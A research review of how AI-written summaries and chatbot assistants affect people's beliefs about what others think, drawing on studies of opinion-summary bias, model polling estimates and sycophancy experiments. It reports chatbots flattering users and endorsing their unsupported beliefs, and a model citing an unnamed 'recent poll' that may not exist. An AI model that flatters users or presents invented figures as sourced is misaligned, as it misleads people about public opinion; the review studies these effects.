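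Without the number of comments, the user also can't tell how weak the evidence is. If the 100 commenters were a random sample of the country, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so national support could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. But they chose to comment, so the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested two kinds of summary with 144 people who read simulated discussion threads. One kind described the discussion in words, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The written summaries made polarized threads seem more balanced than they were, and people who read them changed their own opinions less. The percentages made people conform more to the majority than reading the comments alone did.

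The misperception of balance is direct evidence that a summary can distort beliefs about what other people think, at least the people in a thread. The percentages preserve the 55–45 split, but they may also lead a reader to give too much weight to a small or unrepresentative group, as Engelmann and Strobel's lottery participants did.

### Whether summaries favor the majority

Several researchers have compared AI summaries with the opinions they condense. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked Americans for their opinions, collected 1,000 responses to each question, and had models summarize them. In a closer analysis of two questions, every model's summaries were less representative of people who thought most Americans disagreed with them than of people who did not think so.

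That grouping is based on second-order beliefs. Participants were counted as a minority if they said their opinion differed from most people's, but people are often wrong about this, so some may have held the majority view without knowing it. The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions, which avoids this problem but may select people who expressed a common view in an odd way. Lower scores for minority opinions are partly unavoidable, because a short summary that allots space by how many people hold each opinion will give them less. The loss is more serious when the summary omits a minority's reasons altogether.

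*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) offers indirect evidence that ordinary summaries overemphasize the majority. Its method selects a small set of opinions with the same distribution as the full set and uses a model to summarize only those. For product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts, these summaries reflected the range of opinion better than standard ones. This suggests that giving a model more comments does not necessarily make its summary more representative.

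### Whether summaries sound too positive

Summaries can also be more positive than the opinions they summarize, which could lead readers to overestimate how satisfied other people are. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. On a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The difference was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

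Part of this difference may come from comparing one text with an average of many. Suppose 86% of a hotel's reviews score 0.94 and the other 14% score −0.70. Their average is 0.71. A single summary that gave 14% of its space to complaints could score close to 0.94, because the software adds up positive and negative words and then compresses the total, which puts a mostly positive text near the top of the scale. The summary would look biased even though it was proportionate. This is less likely to explain why the difference was greater for poorly rated hotels, although the two ways of averaging also differ most when reviews are mixed.

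Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, examined the selection of posts and the writing of summaries separately. They studied 2,421 trending hashtags on the Chinese social network Weibo, which publishes AI summaries of users' posts. Weibo's system based each summary on about 9 posts, while an average of 266 posts used the hashtag during the week the researchers examined. The selected posts were more positive than the full set, and the summaries were more positive still. Some of the posts in the full set may have appeared after the summary was written, so the system could not have selected them, but this would not explain why the summaries were more positive than the posts they were based on.

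Liu and Zhang also compared hashtags with and without summaries and found no significant difference in how the tone of later posts changed. This is weak evidence that the summaries are harmless. At the time, users had to open a hashtag, scroll to a folded box and click on it to read the full summary, so many probably never did. People can also misjudge what others feel without changing the tone of their own posts.

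Some systems make their summaries less positive than the original. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested whether four models kept the original framing when they summarized Amazon reviews and media interviews. Most of the models changed the framing in about 15% of cases, while Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, changed it in 34.5%. With Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. These were older models summarizing one text at a time, while Tripadvisor and Weibo combine many people's posts. Still, the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the material, so readers would not know which way to correct for it.

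### What summaries do to readers

A summary can affect its readers even when the original sources are right below it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasized benefits, some had one that emphasized harms, and some had none. Both kinds of summary shifted readers' attitudes in the direction they emphasized, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the attitudes of people who saw no summary.

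The effects on people's intentions and policy support were less consistent. Summaries about harms reduced support for related policies by 0.23 standard deviations, but summaries about benefits did not significantly increase it. Harm summaries affected attitudes more when placed at the top of the page than in the middle, while placement made no significant difference for benefit summaries. The researchers deliberately made the summaries one-sided, so the experiment shows how much a slanted summary can matter but not how often real summaries are slanted. It measured only participants' own views.

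Summaries can also change the discussion that later readers see. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on simulated social media platforms and found that summaries raised the quality of comments without consistently making them more toxic. As the title indicates, people also engaged less. Better comments would help readers understand the other side's reasons. But if the people who stop commenting differ from those who continue, the next summary will draw on an even less representative sample.

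In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared AI summaries with the kind of customer reviews they condense. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The summaries came from Amazon, but the researchers reversed the judgments in them to create positive and negative versions of the same text. The reviews were also either all positive or all negative, so some participants read a positive summary and four negative reviews of the same camera.

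The summaries moved people's opinions of the products by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Summaries had much more influence when people saw them before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, and when the two conflicted, people generally sided with the reviews. On real pages, however, the summary often comes first, and shoppers who stop there miss the reviews that could have changed their minds.

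Participants also seemed to underestimate the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people rely on summaries without realizing it, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. Participants were also ranking helpfulness, which is not quite the same as influence. Someone may call four detailed reviews more helpful because they explain what is wrong with a camera, while knowing that the summary had already put them off it.

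Amazon's summaries begin with "Customers say", so they are explicitly about other people's opinions. Wang and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the products, but didn't ask them to estimate how many customers were satisfied. When the researchers asked whether any information was missing, several participants said they would have liked to see how the ratings were distributed.

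## How accurately assistants report what the public thinks

People can ask an assistant how customer ratings are distributed or how many voters support a congestion charge. A numerical answer is clearer than "most", but it may be wrong, and the likely errors depend on where the assistant got the number.

### Where the number comes from

An assistant can quote a poll it finds online, recall a survey result from its training data, or guess from patterns in its training text.

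A quoted poll may be out of date or may have asked a slightly different question. A poll on the congestion charge taken before the city announced a price may be a poor guide to support afterward. Good polls also disagree. Quinnipiac University and ABC News/Ipsos both measured Donald Trump's favorability between August 23 and 27, 2024, but Quinnipiac phoned likely voters while ABC surveyed adults online. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, compared AI models' estimates with both polls and found that the estimates were lower than Quinnipiac's figure and higher than ABC's.

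The assistant may also misreport what it finds. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots with search on news questions in February 2026. Accuracy was 16–17% lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from five options. The questions were about news, not polls, but people who ask what the public thinks don't usually list possible answers either.

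A polling figure that an assistant recalls from training is at least as old as its training data, and the answer may not reveal this. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put thousands of questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had no internet access, repeatedly cited "a recent poll" in which 40% of voters trusted the Democratic candidate most on the economy and 35% the Republican. It didn't name the pollster or the candidates. The figures could have come from an old poll, a mixture of several polls or no poll at all, but to a reader they appear to be quoted from a specific poll.

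An assistant's guesses about public opinion reflect the problems of the text it learned from. People who write a lot about politics are overrepresented in that text, and outsiders wrote much of what it contains about any group. Guessed percentages can also contradict one another. When Cen and colleagues had GPT-4o predict exit polls, it gave a lower share expecting life to be better for the next generation among all voters than among Trump voters, Harris voters or Biden voters. An overall share can't be lower than the share in every group that makes it up.

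When an assistant links to a dated poll, the user can check the figure it quotes. Without a source, the user can't tell a recalled figure from a guess.

### Candidate favorability in 2024

Parikh and colleagues used the same collection of answers to test whether models could estimate a public opinion figure directly. The models had to predict what percentage of voters in an exit poll would report a favorable opinion of each candidate. The researchers compared predictions from nine versions of the models with five polls from that summer and fall.

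All nine models overestimated Kamala Harris's favorability on average. The median model put it at about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the average poll, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80%. A guess of 50% would have been closer than the median model's estimate. The errors for Trump were smaller, typically 5 to 10 points, and the estimates were too high or too low depending on the poll. Parikh and colleagues suggest this is because the models had a decade of text about Trump's public standing but much less about Harris's.

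Internet access did not consistently make the estimates more accurate. However, the researchers who collected the answers had attached an outside search tool to several 2024 models, so this result is a poor guide to assistants with built-in search in late 2026. The question also called for a forecast, so a model that predicted a rise in Harris's popularity by November would have looked wrong beside an August poll even if it had the August figure. That could explain a few points of the error, but hardly the 80% estimates.

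Some models refused to answer, sometimes inconsistently. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, gave percentages for Trump but declined to speculate about Harris. The nine versions in each comparison were therefore those most willing to give a number, and they may have been more overconfident than the rest.

### Estimating the opinions of particular groups

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini to estimate what a particular group thinks. They took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. In one method, the model answered each question 20 times while playing a member of the group. In the other, it estimated the percentage of the group that would choose each answer.

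The direct estimates were closer than role-play to the group's true average in 73% of cases. Their average error was about 15% of the response range, or 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Role-play was worse largely because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. If 60% of moderate women support a policy, a model that always plays a typical moderate woman may report 100%. An assistant could make the same mistake by imagining a typical conservative and presenting that person's opinion to the user as the group's.

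Direct estimates were less accurate for conservative groups than for moderates. Gong and colleagues tested only one small model, and its training data might have included summaries of the survey, which would make it look more accurate than it is on new questions.

Role-play also produces distortions when the characters are much more detailed. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025, revised April 2026), Kim, Wang and colleagues used data from 978 respondents to the December 2024 wave of Climate Change in the American Mind, a nationally representative survey. They gave six models each person's age, race, gender, education, income, politics, region and religiosity, and had the models answer 20 of the survey's questions as that person. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

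The models made less concerned groups seem more concerned about the climate than they were, and more concerned groups seem less concerned. They also tended to predict that women were more concerned than men of the same race. This was true of White and Hispanic respondents, but Black men were slightly more concerned than Black women. The models underestimated concern among Black conservative men more than among any other group. They also underestimated it among Hispanic conservative women and overestimated it among Black conservative women.

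The results for these narrow groups are uncertain because the sample included only 105 Black respondents. If they were as conservative as the whole sample, about 16 of them were conservative men. The compression of opinion across all 978 people is better supported.

A model can understate the differences between groups and still estimate national opinion correctly. Suppose that half the country is liberal and half conservative, and that 90% of liberals and 30% of conservatives support a climate policy. A model that estimates 80% and 40% is wrong about both groups but right that 60% of the country supports the policy. Someone who asked it about the other side would think the two sides were closer than they are. The usual complaint is that people make the opposite mistake and exaggerate how extreme their opponents are.

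Newer models may exaggerate instead, at least on some topics. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (November 2026) had three recent models predict individual Americans' answers about vaccine safety. All three were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by an average of 1.62 response categories for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, while GPT-5.4-mini was off by 0.86 and 0.61. Claude also predicted the most skepticism about vaccines of the three, which suggests it overstated Republicans' doubts.

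All three studies tested models without giving them a poll to consult, so they are evidence about the guesses an assistant might make when it finds no survey. Surveys are more likely to be missing for a small group or a local issue than for a national issue.

### Predicting what people think others think

Unlike Kim and colleagues, who examined opinions about the climate, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, examined perceptions of those opinions. They used the 125-country survey in which people underestimated how many others would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. The models had to predict the average guess in each country, not the actual share of people willing to give.

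| Model | Average error with only the country's name | Average error with full information about the country |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 points | 7.0 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 points | 13.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 points | 14.8 points |

The full information included demographic and economic figures, average temperature and the true share of willing people. Including the true share made Claude's and Llama's predictions more accurate but GPT's and Gemini's less accurate, because GPT and Gemini predicted that people's guesses would be closer to the truth than they were. People's guesses were 28.7 points too low in the average country, while Claude predicted a shortfall of 27.3 points and Gemini predicted 14.2.

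Claude was about as accurate as an ordinary statistical regression using the same information. All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access, probably because their training data contain less text from these places. Attaching the wrong country names to the data barely changed the models' errors, so they seem to have relied on the information they were given rather than on memorized published results.

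A model can accurately predict what people guess about public support and still mislead someone who asks about actual support. If 69% of people would pay and the average person guesses 43%, then a model that answers 43% predicts the guess correctly but underestimates willingness to pay by 26 points. Much writing about climate politics is pessimistic about other people, so a model that learned from it might repeat that pessimism when a user asks how many would pay. Powdthavee and Geiger did not test this, since their full version gave the models the true share.

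### Whether models project

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2025) tested language models for the false consensus effect, using the four stories that Ross and colleagues gave to Stanford students. Four models, all from early 2024 or before, each played 40 different students. When the models chose freely, they nearly always made the same choice. In the term-paper story, three of them chose individual papers for all 40 students. So the researchers told each model which option it had chosen, then asked it to estimate how many people would agree.

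The table gives the own-view gap in percentage points.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Stanford students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual term papers | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Sign the release | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Pay the speeding fine | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Cut the space program | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

Averaged over the four stories, the gap is about 8 points for Llama 2 and GPT-4, about 14 for Claude and Mixtral, and 17 for the students. The models differ so much from story to story that these averages are weak evidence of how any of them would do on a new question. Choi and colleagues list the students' gap on the space program as 17.2 points, but that is the average for all four stories. The correct figure is 8.9, which means three of the four models projected at least as much as the students on that question.

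The models in the experiment estimated support for a choice that the researchers had assigned to them, so the results do not establish that an assistant tells users that most people agree with them. An assistant that projects a fixed opinion of its own will give everyone the same wrong figure, while one that takes on the user's position and projects from that will give supporters and opponents different figures.

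The study also tested something slightly closer to a user arguing for a view before asking how common it is. When the researchers gave GPT-4 arguments for its assigned choice, its gap in the supermarket story rose from 8.3 points to 20.0. When they gave it arguments against that choice, the gap reversed to −9.5. But irrelevant text also raised the gap, to 19.5, so agreement with the arguments can't be the whole explanation. Having GPT-4 reason step by step nearly eliminated its gap on the space program but made no difference in the supermarket story. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so these older results may not apply to them.

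### When other AI agents hide their opinions

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether AI agents can infer private opinions from a public discussion. Each simulated group had 20 agents, 16 of which were instructed to oppose a policy privately. In group discussions, 64% to 94% of these opponents made supportive or neutral statements, depending on the model. The researcher then privately asked opponents from three models what percentage of the group opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimate was 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7.

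This looks like pluralistic ignorance, but the instructions had also told the opponents that most others seemed to support the policy and that they should try to fit in. Opponents often kept conforming without these instructions, but the test of their estimates doesn't separate what they inferred from what they had been told. One of the Kimi figures must also be wrong, because the average estimate couldn't be 42% if only 0.1% of estimates were below 50%, as the paper reports.

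The agents may also have corrected for some of the conformity. About 87% of the GPT-4o agents who opposed the policy hid their views, so only around 10% of the group would have appeared to oppose it. The estimate of 49% was much closer to the truth, perhaps because each opponent knew its own opinion and counted it as evidence.

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a similar way. Four agents privately chose whether to approve a case, block it or send it for review. They then read ambiguous comments attributed to their peers and estimated what the others had privately decided. Gemini 3.5 Flash was wrong 77% of the time and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 67%, which is about the error rate of random guessing among three options. But the researchers had written the comments to hint at an incorrect decision, whatever the agents had actually chosen, so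 an agent that relied on them would misjudge its peers' decisions. After seeing the real private decisions, Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 95% of the cases in which it had abandoned a correct answer.

Neither experiment involves a user asking about the public, but both are relevant because an assistant that estimates opinion from posts and comments also sees only what people choose to say. If most residents privately support the congestion charge but keep quiet about it, an accurate summary of the online debate will make support look too low. An anonymous poll is more likely to reveal their support.

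### Whether the figure depends on who is asking

Models change their political answers to suit the user, but it is unclear whether they also change their estimates of how many people hold a view. Cen and colleagues added phrases such as "I am a Republican" to their questions and found that GPT-4o's answers were especially sensitive to party. They measured differences in wording but did not measure whether any percentages changed. GPT-4o's exit poll predictions varied with the form of the prompt, but some of the prompt variations were instructions about how to format the answer. Parikh and colleagues used only the answers to prompts without a stated identity. The data are public, so other researchers could compare the 2024 models' answers with and without a stated identity.

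Later work has mostly measured the assistant's own position. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had simulated users reveal their views on subjects such as abortion and Catalan independence, then tracked the stance of the replies. A model could take a more conservative stance with a conservative user and still cite the same poll results to every user.

An assistant that uses search could still choose a poll with a flattering result, though search might stop it from inventing one. In August 2024, it could have accurately quoted the Quinnipiac result to Trump's supporters and the ABC result to his opponents, leaving the two groups with different ideas of how popular he was.

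### Compared with an unaided guess

An inaccurate assistant can still help someone whose own guess would have been worse. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) reanalyzes a 2021 survey of 6,119 American adults. On average, they underestimated public worry about climate change by 21 points and support for four climate policies by 26 to 36 points. An assistant that quoted almost any competent poll would have been closer. The largest error was about building renewable energy on public land, which 80% of respondents supported, while the average guess was about 44%.

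The comparison is less clear when the assistant has to guess. In the study by Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's average error was about 15 points. That is smaller than these underestimates, but it covers different questions and groups within the country. Researchers also tend to study climate policy because people are so wrong about it. The other direct test, on Harris's favorability, has no matching guesses from the public.

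*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people and a chatbot on the same six questions about environmentally friendly shopping. When 248 Democrats guessed how a typical Republican would answer, they underestimated Republicans' support by about 1.5 standard deviations, enough to mistake moderate supporters for opponents. A chatbot playing a Republican was far more accurate. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by only 0.24 standard deviations, so a chatbot had less error to correct.

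Models also did well in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). 555 Americans rated how appropriate various behaviors were, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96% to 99% of participants. But participants were giving their own opinions rather than guessing the average, so someone who knew exactly what others thought but disagreed would have counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues argue that people rate appropriateness partly by estimating the shared norm, which is plausible for laughing at an interview but less plausible for a divisive policy.

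The models still made some large mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 2.7 for reading in church, while participants gave it 6.4. The four models' errors were also correlated, so a user who checked one assistant's answer against another's could easily get the same mistake from both.

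## What people believe about others after using an assistant

A wrong answer misleads only the people who believe it, so researchers need to test an assistant's users as well as its figures. Ideally, a study would have some people use an assistant and others not, then ask everyone to estimate what other people think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) came closest to this. It mainly studied how chatbots affect people's decisions, but it also asked participants to guess what others had decided.

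### An experiment with paid guesses

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 American adults make ten decisions each, drawn at random from a set of 30. In one, participants chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount would double but had a 10% chance of getting lost. In others, they divided money between a savings account and a stock fund, worked out a tax bill, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

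Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as toward sending a lot or sending little. For about a third of the decisions, they then made their final choice without help. For the rest, they chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before choosing. Half of these chats were with an ordinary chatbot, and half were with a more sycophantic one, which had the same instructions plus a line telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning. Each chat opened with a prewritten message stating the person's leaning, which participants edited only 14% of the time.

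After each decision, participants guessed what percentage of the others had chosen above a set threshold, such as sending more than $1.50. They earned an extra $0.25 if one of their guesses, picked at random, was within five percentage points of the truth.

The analysis compares people who leaned toward the higher option with people who leaned toward the lower one:

guess = α + β₀·*Up* + β₁·(*Chat* × *Up*) + β₂·(*Chat* × *Down*) + error

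*Up* is 1 for people who leaned toward the higher option and 0 for everyone else, *Down* is the reverse, and *Chat* is 1 if the person talked to the chatbot. Without a chat, the average guess is α among people who leaned down and α + β₀ among people who leaned up, so β₀ is the gap between the two averages. A chat changes the average by β₂ for people who leaned down and by β₁ for people who leaned up, so the gap changes by β₁ − β₂. If this difference is negative, the two groups' guesses moved closer together.

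This measure is nearly the same as the own-view gap, but it sorts people by their leaning before the chat instead of by their final decision. That makes the comparison fairer, because a chat can change what people decide. Sorting them by their decisions would put different kinds of people in each group depending on whether they had chatted.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the same regression on participants' decisions and on their certainty that the higher option was right. The table gives the results in standard deviations. Where a cell has two figures, the second is adjusted for differences between tasks and between participants.

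| Outcome | Gap without a chat | Change after ordinary chat | Change after more sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own decision | 1.03 | −0.22 / −0.21 | −0.03 / −0.04 |
| Certainty that the higher option is right | 0.80 | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.12 / +0.12 |
| Guess about others' decisions | 0.55 | −0.07 / −0.11 | −0.02 / 0.00 |

The participants projected their own preferences onto others, as people usually do. Those who leaned toward the higher option guessed that more people would choose it than other participants did, by 0.55 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 12% or 20%, depending on the version of the analysis, and the more sycophantic chatbot left it almost unchanged.

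The evidence for the reduction is not very strong. In the simple version, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to just above zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. In the adjusted version, which Conlon and Schwardmann cite, it runs from −0.19 to −0.03. The difference between the two chatbots is also statistically significant only in the adjusted version.

The reduction is small too. If guesses about a typical task had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the original gap would be about 14 points and the ordinary chatbot would have narrowed it by 2 or 3. In Luzsa and Mayr's experiments, an agreeing feed may have widened the gap by about the same amount, relative to a balanced feed. This comparison is rough because the 25 points is an assumption and the feeds covered political topics that the German participants already knew well. Conlon and Schwardmann did not include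 a feed, so their experiment cannot show which technology is worse.

### What the smaller gap means

The regression gives some reason to think that people's guesses became more accurate, although a smaller gap between the groups doesn't guarantee a smaller error. After an ordinary chat, people who leaned up lowered their guesses by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations, and people who leaned down raised theirs by 0.02 to 0.04, so the overall average barely moved. When two equally large groups move toward each other by the same amount, without crossing or passing the truth, the error of their average guesses falls if the truth lies between them. If the truth lies outside both guesses, the error stays the same, because one group gains as much accuracy as the other loses. But these figures combine 30 tasks. In some of them, the chatbot could have moved both groups in the same wrong direction, and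 errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the total. Comparing each guess with the true percentage would show whether accuracy improved, and the researchers needed those percentages to pay the bonuses.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot taught participants anything about other people. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants saw the ordinary chat as informative about others' choices. A simpler explanation is that the chat changed participants' own decisions, and they projected from those as usual. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap in decisions by about a fifth. If guesses about others depended only on people's own final decisions, and did so linearly, the gap in guesses should also have shrunk by a fifth, or about 0.11 standard deviations. It shrank by 0.07 or 0.11. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the same calculation predicts a reduction of 0.02, and the actual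 reduction was 0.02 or zero.

Projection could therefore explain the whole effect, although the match does not prove that it did. Participants could also have reasoned that an argument that changed their mind would change other people's. Either way, they would be guessing about others from their own experience, not from anything the chatbot said about what others do.

In one of the tasks that required people to think about others, three strangers each had $3 and secretly chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew by 20% before they split it equally. One participant who was leaning toward giving little told the more sycophantic chatbot that people had been less than generous in the past. The chatbot called this experience "a valuable guide" and later said it was reasonable not to trust the others. The participant gave nothing. The chatbot had endorsed a second-order belief with no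 evidence about the other two players. One conversation cannot show how common this was, but a user who says that everyone opposes the congestion charge could get the same kind of reply.

### Why slanted advice did not push people apart

On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the view the user was already leaning toward, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. If each side had equally many arguments available, these shares would correspond to filters with a *k* of about 1.6 and 3.4. Someone who took the arguments at face value should have become more committed to their first idea.

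Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would push the two groups' decisions further apart. The survey first asked whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge may have encouraged that answer. The experts were also predicting people's decisions, not people's guesses about others.

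Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect a chatbot to take their side and discount what it says accordingly, much like the informed users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Users still get useful information from it, which brings them closer to the best decision and so to each other. If the chatbot is more sycophantic than they expect, they discount it too little, and its slant offsets some of this effect.

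How much a chatbot's agreement should raise someone's confidence depends on how often it agrees with people who are wrong. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) is a registered experiment that varies this rate. Its prepared AI answers agree with 75% of correct responses and with either 25% or 45% of wrong ones. Someone who is 50% sure of an answer should become 75% sure when the first AI agrees, but only about 63% sure when the second does. A person used to the first AI who unknowingly switched to the second would therefore be overconfident by about 12 points when it agreed. Half of the planned 800 participants answer questions about political and social misperceptions, so the experiment could shed light on what people believe about other groups. But its main outcome is how participants rate the AI's answers, and the May 2026 registry entry contains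 only the plan.

Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's other results fit the discounting explanation. Among people who used AI tools at least weekly, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in decisions by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among people who used them less often. Regular users have had more chances to learn how agreeable chatbots are. But they also found the chats more useful, so they may have taken the advice more seriously.

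Useful information could also have made people's decisions converge, even without much discounting. Decisions converged more in conversations where the chatbot gave more objective facts. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors than those who had no chat. Many of Enke's participants failed to correct even for a filter they understood, so most chatbot users probably don't calculate an accurate discount. But a rough sense that chatbots are too nice may be enough for decisions like these.

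The ordinary chatbot was fairly typical of what people use. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages to 102 other models, including ones as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three-quarters were less slanted than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less slanted than the more sycophantic one. Models have not become significantly more or less slanted since 2024.

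These models received one opening message and no other information about the user. An assistant with a long memory of its user could be more agreeable, as several models were in Jain and colleagues' tests. If memory made an assistant behave like the more sycophantic chatbot, the experiment suggests that the assistant would stop narrowing the gap but would not widen it. But three minutes of advice about money is a weak basis for predicting the effect of months of political conversation, and Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identities.

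### Asking users about the other party

A few experiments deal more directly with politics. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants wrote down an opinion, checked an AI summary of it, and rated their agreement with a statement on the issue from 0 to 100. They also estimated how Democrats and Republicans would rate it. After a conversation with an AI, they gave all three ratings again. The difference between the two party estimates measures how far apart a person thinks the parties are.

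As the title indicates, the researchers were trying to reduce polarization, so their chatbot is not a good model of an ordinary assistant. A smaller perceived distance between the parties is also not always more accurate. Suppose the true averages are 80 for Democrats and 40 for Republicans. Someone who guesses 80 and 30 before the conversation and 65 and 50 afterward sees the parties as 35 points closer together, but the first pair of guesses was more accurate. The wording of the second set of questions could also be a problem, because they ask how Democrats and Republicans would "now" rate the statement, and some participants might take "now" to mean after hearing the same arguments.

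*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* compares partisans' guesses about the other party with that party's actual views. Its chatbots, which played members of the two parties, expressed more extreme environmental views than real partisans do. The Republican chatbot was still more accurate than Democrats' guesses about Republicans. But Republicans were already nearly right about Democrats, so an exaggerated Democratic chatbot could have made their estimates worse. The same assistant could therefore make one group's beliefs about what others think more accurate and another group's less accurate.

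The closest evidence on summaries is still Govers and colleagues' experiment on discussion threads, but its summaries were not personalized. No published experiment appears to have given people personalized news summaries and then asked them to estimate public opinion, so the effect of a morning briefing that an assistant writes for one reader is unknown.

### How agreement affects users' own judgments

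Many more studies have measured how chatbots affect people's opinions of themselves and of political issues. But people who become surer of their own view do not necessarily think that more people share it. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot made each group more certain that its own side was right, widening the gap in certainty by 0.12 standard deviations, but it did not widen the gap in guesses about others.

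Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Their 2025 preprint describes a test with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

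In one of the preprint's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that nobody in this comparison judged their conflict without first talking to a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot might have made people more self-righteous, the other might have made them more self-critical, or both might have happened.

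The experiment came close to measuring a second-order belief, but participants rated how right they were, not how many people would agree with them. Someone whose assistant says they did nothing wrong might well conclude that most people would take their side, and that guess could be roughly checked against the Reddit votes. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. If this makes users forget how the situation looks to others, their guesses about what others think could become less accurate even if the chatbot never mentions public opinion.

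*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political conversations with chatbots, involving 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes them in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with an ordinary version, others with a version told to validate their views or a version told to question them, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third added Claude and Gemini and tested whether facts or validation mattered more.

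After talking to the sycophantic chatbots, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbots had no effect on attitudes, so the results depend on instructions that most users would never give.

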